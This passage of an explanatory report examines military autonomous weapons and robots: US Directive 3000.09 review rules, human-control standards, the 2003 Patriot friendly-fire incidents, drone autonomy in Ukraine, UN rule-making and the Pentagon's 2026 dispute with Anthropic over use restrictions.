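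| Phantom, a humanoid | Sent to Ukraine, 2026 | Reconnaissance | None |

Field trials showed that LS3 could follow a squad over rough ground, but that the noise of its engine would have given away the Marines' position. A laboratory test of walking and lifting wouldn't have counted that noise as a failure.

There is very little evidence on humanoid robots in defence. TIME reported in March 2026 that the US company Foundation had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine. Two robots can show whether a humanoid copes with mud and cold, but they can't show much more than that.

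Most evidence on military autonomy therefore comes from drones, and only some of it applies to ground robots. Software that recognises a tank from the air may also help a robot on the ground, but a drone doesn't have to climb rubble or tell a frightened resident from a fighter in a doorway. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close combat on the ground.

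### Which weapons need senior approval

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

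Consider a four-legged robot that guards a base.

| What the robot does | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Patrols with cameras and no weapon | No, because the directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms |
| Fires only at targets a soldier has selected | No |
| Selects and shoots down attacking drones while a soldier can stop it | No, if it is defending a staffed base against a sudden or mass attack |
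| Selects and shoots at people while a soldier can stop it | Yes |

Two other exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles, and non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that use no physical force and act only against equipment.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode intended for autonomous attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but operators reportedly still approve each attack. Whether such a drone needs senior review may therefore depend on what the buyer intends, since the software could be identical either way.

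An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs senior approval both before formal development and before fielding. Development must be approved by the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must also approve fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Fielding includes operational use of a prototype, so a combat deployment described as a pilot still needs review.

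A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Officials still have to decide which differences are substantial, but the rule is stricter than California's equivalent list for driverless cars, which omits software updates.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon exempted from the review should still undergo tests.

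### What testing has to show

Before fielding, the senior officials must verify, among other things, that:

- tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- trained operators can understand its status and switch its functions on and off
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- someone is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures
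- lawyers have reviewed it

The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further instructions from the operator.

These are sensible criteria for a gate, but none is given as a number. The directive leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to later work, and defines reducing failures as bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels". Some tolerance is unavoidable, because any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target. But the public has no way to know whether "acceptable" means, for example, one wrong target in 10,000 or one in 100.

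### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determine that its use is appropriately careful and within the law of war. They don't have to control the weapon manually, and the directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

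A commander could study a stretch of road, conclude that only enemy vehicles are using it, and send a weapon that selects its own targets there for the next hour. Nobody would have to approve each attack, or even watch. The commander would remain responsible for the decision to send the weapon.

US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. Just Security suggests that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military doesn't currently authorise offensive ones. That reading goes further than the directive's text, which sets conditions for approving such weapons but doesn't show whether any have met them.

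American diplomats have defended the phrase's vagueness since 2016, arguing that the right amount of judgement depends on the setting. They have a point, since there is less time to approve a ship's defences against incoming missiles than to approve the use of force by a patrol in a town, but this flexibility also makes the standard hard to fail.

### Revisions to the directive

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, but did not revise it in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline for the update was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

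Annual review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly, but 90 days is a short time to rewrite safety rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the Pentagon had sufficiently analysed the risks to US troops and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

Congress is considering limits of its own. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would close a gap, because software that draws up a target list can determine who dies even if a person fires every weapon. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Mark Kelly added in the Senate to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

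### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 popularised. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish contrast it with "nominal" control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. They work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, but their paper is not official policy.

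| Phrase | What it asks for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | People decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon | No fixed meaning of "appropriate" |
| Meaningful human control | A person has enough time, information and power to affect the result | No agreed test |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | People exercise control from design to debriefing | Responsibility may be hard to assign |

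Boardman and McNeish use six dimensions of control that a NATO research team developed. The person needs freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time to act, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. A person can have each of these to a greater or lesser degree. The NATO team also drafted sample engineering requirements with blanks for the numbers, so that a project could specify, for example, how many seconds an operator must have to act. Human control can then be tested against these requirements, provided someone fills in the numbers beforehand.

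Live supervision is only one form of control in this account. It can be impossible when an enemy jams the link, attacks arrive too fast or one person has too many machines to watch. In those cases, people have to exercise control beforehand, through training, tests, legal review, limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, and conditions that make it abort. After a mission, they examine what happened and change the rules or the machine.

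Describing military control as shared among the designer, tester, trainer and commander is more realistic than describing it as one person pressing a button. But responsibility can get lost among them, because each can blame another. The person who authorises a mission therefore needs the power to refuse a badly tested weapon.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, shows that human control can fail even when trained people are in charge. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members.

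The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. In its accident summary, Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) found several contributing causes. The software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

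By the NATO team's dimensions, the crew had the freedom and the means to hold fire, but they had little time, a poor view of the situation and a poor understanding of when the software went wrong. Although a person made the decision, human control was closer to nominal than meaningful.

Days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar without hurting anyone. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired because it was still in automatic mode. The precaution had added a step, but nobody had made sure that everyone understood what that step would do.

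The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and recommended more operator involvement. It also noted how many chances there had been for a mistake, with about 60 Patriot units in the field and 41,000 coalition flights. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and the three incidents would amount to one per 820,000. A test with 10,000 friendly passes and no mistakes could rule out only error rates above about one in 3,300.

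Directive 3000.09 would probably not require senior review of a supervised Patriot defending a base, because it exempts weapons that defend bases against objects, and crewed aircraft count as objects.

Soldiers also shoot the wrong people without automation. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the target was the enemy, so he gave permission to fire, and his platoon wounded two Rangers. He concludes that AI could have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but that a person should still decide whether to fire because machines calculate probabilities and don't understand intent.

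His experience supports the advice about warnings better than the conclusion about who should decide. He had good information and still made the mistake, so someone could equally argue that a machine might have done better. Settling this would require comparing human and machine error rates in the same conditions, which nobody has done for close combat. Until someone does, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to remove the person from the decision, because a faulty model could repeat its mistake across a whole force.

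### How war changes a staged rollout

Military operators cannot assume, as civilian operators usually can, that next month will resemble this month, because their opponents study each new machine and look for ways to defeat it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had learned to jam it, the figure was 6%, a drop that no one could have predicted from the early hits, however many there were.

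When an opponent learns to counter a weapon, the army can update the weapon, but each update needs testing. Suppose the opponent takes six weeks to find a countermeasure, and the army then takes four weeks to write and test a fix. The weapon works well for six weeks out of every ten. If the army cuts those four weeks to one, the weapon works well for six weeks out of every seven. Even careful commanders therefore have a strong reason to shorten tests.

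Jamming also undermines oversight, because step approval and supervision with override both need a working link, which an opponent will try to cut. A robot that stops whenever it loses contact is easy to defeat, while one that carries on does so unsupervised. For a supply robot, a sensible fallback is to return along a route people have already approved. For an armed robot, the safest fallback is to hold fire, but commanders may be unwilling to give an opponent such a simple way to disarm it.

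The Pentagon won't comment on reviews of particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports. It has good reasons, since an enemy would learn from published failures where to attack. But this secrecy removes another safeguard, because the Pentagon is the buyer, user and regulator, and outsiders can't check whether a weapon passed its review or received a waiver. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered a cut of roughly half in the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office, which has a central role under Directive 3000.09.

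Human Rights Watch (2023) wants transparent reviews and few waivers. Legislative text summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory offers a workable compromise: the defence secretary would have to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, including its reason and duration, but could put sensitive details in a classified annex.

Urgency also shortens the stages. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A month later, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance to reform the slow approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

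The argument for deploying weapons quickly is good when delay leaves troops exposed to attack. It justifies early use of a weapon that fires only at drones over a base, with a crew ready to stop it, but not extending that approval to weapons that fire at people, because hitting the wrong target would do much more harm.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Ukraine provides the most evidence on the effects of these pressures. Watling and Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes. One remedy for jamming is software that steers the drone over the last stretch after the pilot has chosen a target, so the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot.

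Bondar (2025), writing for CSIS, a US research institute, put the success rate at 10% to 20% without such autonomous navigation and about 70% to 80% with it. On average, an army needs nearly seven drones to hit one target at a 15% success rate, but between one and two at 75%. These estimates come from wartime practice, not controlled trials, but even a much smaller gain would encourage both sides to adopt the software.

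This is still autonomy in steering, since a person selects the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final groups of targets. Just Security describes drones that could then adjust their path without a communications link, prioritise among the targets and detonate. Russia's V2U drone reportedly selects its own targets, but that claim comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Analysts disagree about whether a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone attacked people autonomously in Libya, and the drone's maker disputes that it did.

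None of these accounts includes a count of mistaken strikes. They show that some autonomy helps drones get through jamming, but they are poor evidence on whether machines can tell soldiers from civilians.

The time between approval and attack matters too. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones search that area for tanks, they may attack vehicles the commander never considered. With a gap of 20 seconds, the area would be 3,600 times smaller. A limit on how old an approval can be would therefore be a useful addition to the directive, which doesn't specify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets.

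### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous systems. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The stated reason is that military purchasing can't keep up with the technology (Oliverio (2026), *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

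Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

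A single organisation could improve testing by collecting failures from every service and noticing patterns that each would miss on its own. But the approved mission is to build affordable uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale, and the memo's description of it doesn't mention testing. Directive 3000.09 would bind the new commander like the others, so a great deal depends on how much the Pentagon weakens or strengthens it.

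### The UN decision to draft rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for 13 years. In March 2026, several pressed for binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

On 21 November 2026, governments at the convention's conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

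A binding treaty would give an army that limits its use of autonomous weapons some assurance that its opponents must do the same. Compliance would be difficult to check, though. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software change could turn one into the other. States might still agree on limits that investigators could check after an attack, such as a duty to keep records and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

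### Whether a supplier may restrict military use

General-purpose robots and AI models depend on updates from their makers, so a supplier can keep some power over a military system after selling it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was about how far a supplier may limit what the military does.

In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according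 to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

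Anthropic argued that today's AI models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that elected governments and the law, not a company, should set the limits. It also didn't want to depend on a supplier's permission during an operation.

Both arguments have some merit. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and "any lawful use" is a loose limit when US policy permits autonomous weapons. But a company's rules can change with its management, and a rival may sell without such rules, so private contracts are an unreliable way to govern the use of force.

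A contract clause against a certain use doesn't let a company switch off a robot during a battle, but control of the robot's updates might. The White House memorandum addresses this technical power by requiring that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

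For robots, this makes it harder for a maker, or someone who has hijacked the maker's systems, to halt an army's fleet. But the maker may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, and it could no longer stop every unit by itself. The military would need its own means of suspending the fleet and a fast way for makers to warn it.

### From civilian robots to armies and police

Companies that make humanoids for warehouses also want military customers. Agility Robotics' *Safeguarding America’s Humanoid Future* asks the US government to define ways of buying humanoids for supply work "without weaponization". A military depot with flat floors and fenced work areas is much like GXO's warehouse, so Digit's civilian record would be fairly useful evidence of how it would perform there. That record would be much less useful for a muddy supply point under jamming, so the robot should start again there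 with a small trial.

A maker's promise not to arm its robots gives only partial protection. Agility, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and three other companies made such a pledge in 2022. Chinese forces have since shown robot dogs with rifles that resemble Unitree's, though the company denies selling to the military. Anyone can buy a commercial robot through a reseller and bolt a weapon to it. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, so its safeguards don't apply to a robot converted to that use.

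A US programme also gives surplus military equipment, including bomb-disposal robots, to police forces. In July 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive to a gunman who had killed five officers, then detonated it. The issue was the robot's new lethal role rather than autonomy, since officers controlled it throughout. They gave it that role during an emergency, with no earlier stage in which anyone had tested or debated it.

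In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots for lethal force in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. Directive 3000.09 applies only to the Defense Department, so cities and states have to write their own rules. They shouldn't rely on a robot's military approval, because police face different laws on force and usually work among the people they are meant to protect. A police department that acquires a robot for bomb disposal should treat any use of force as a new task, which elected officials must approve in public before an emergency arises.
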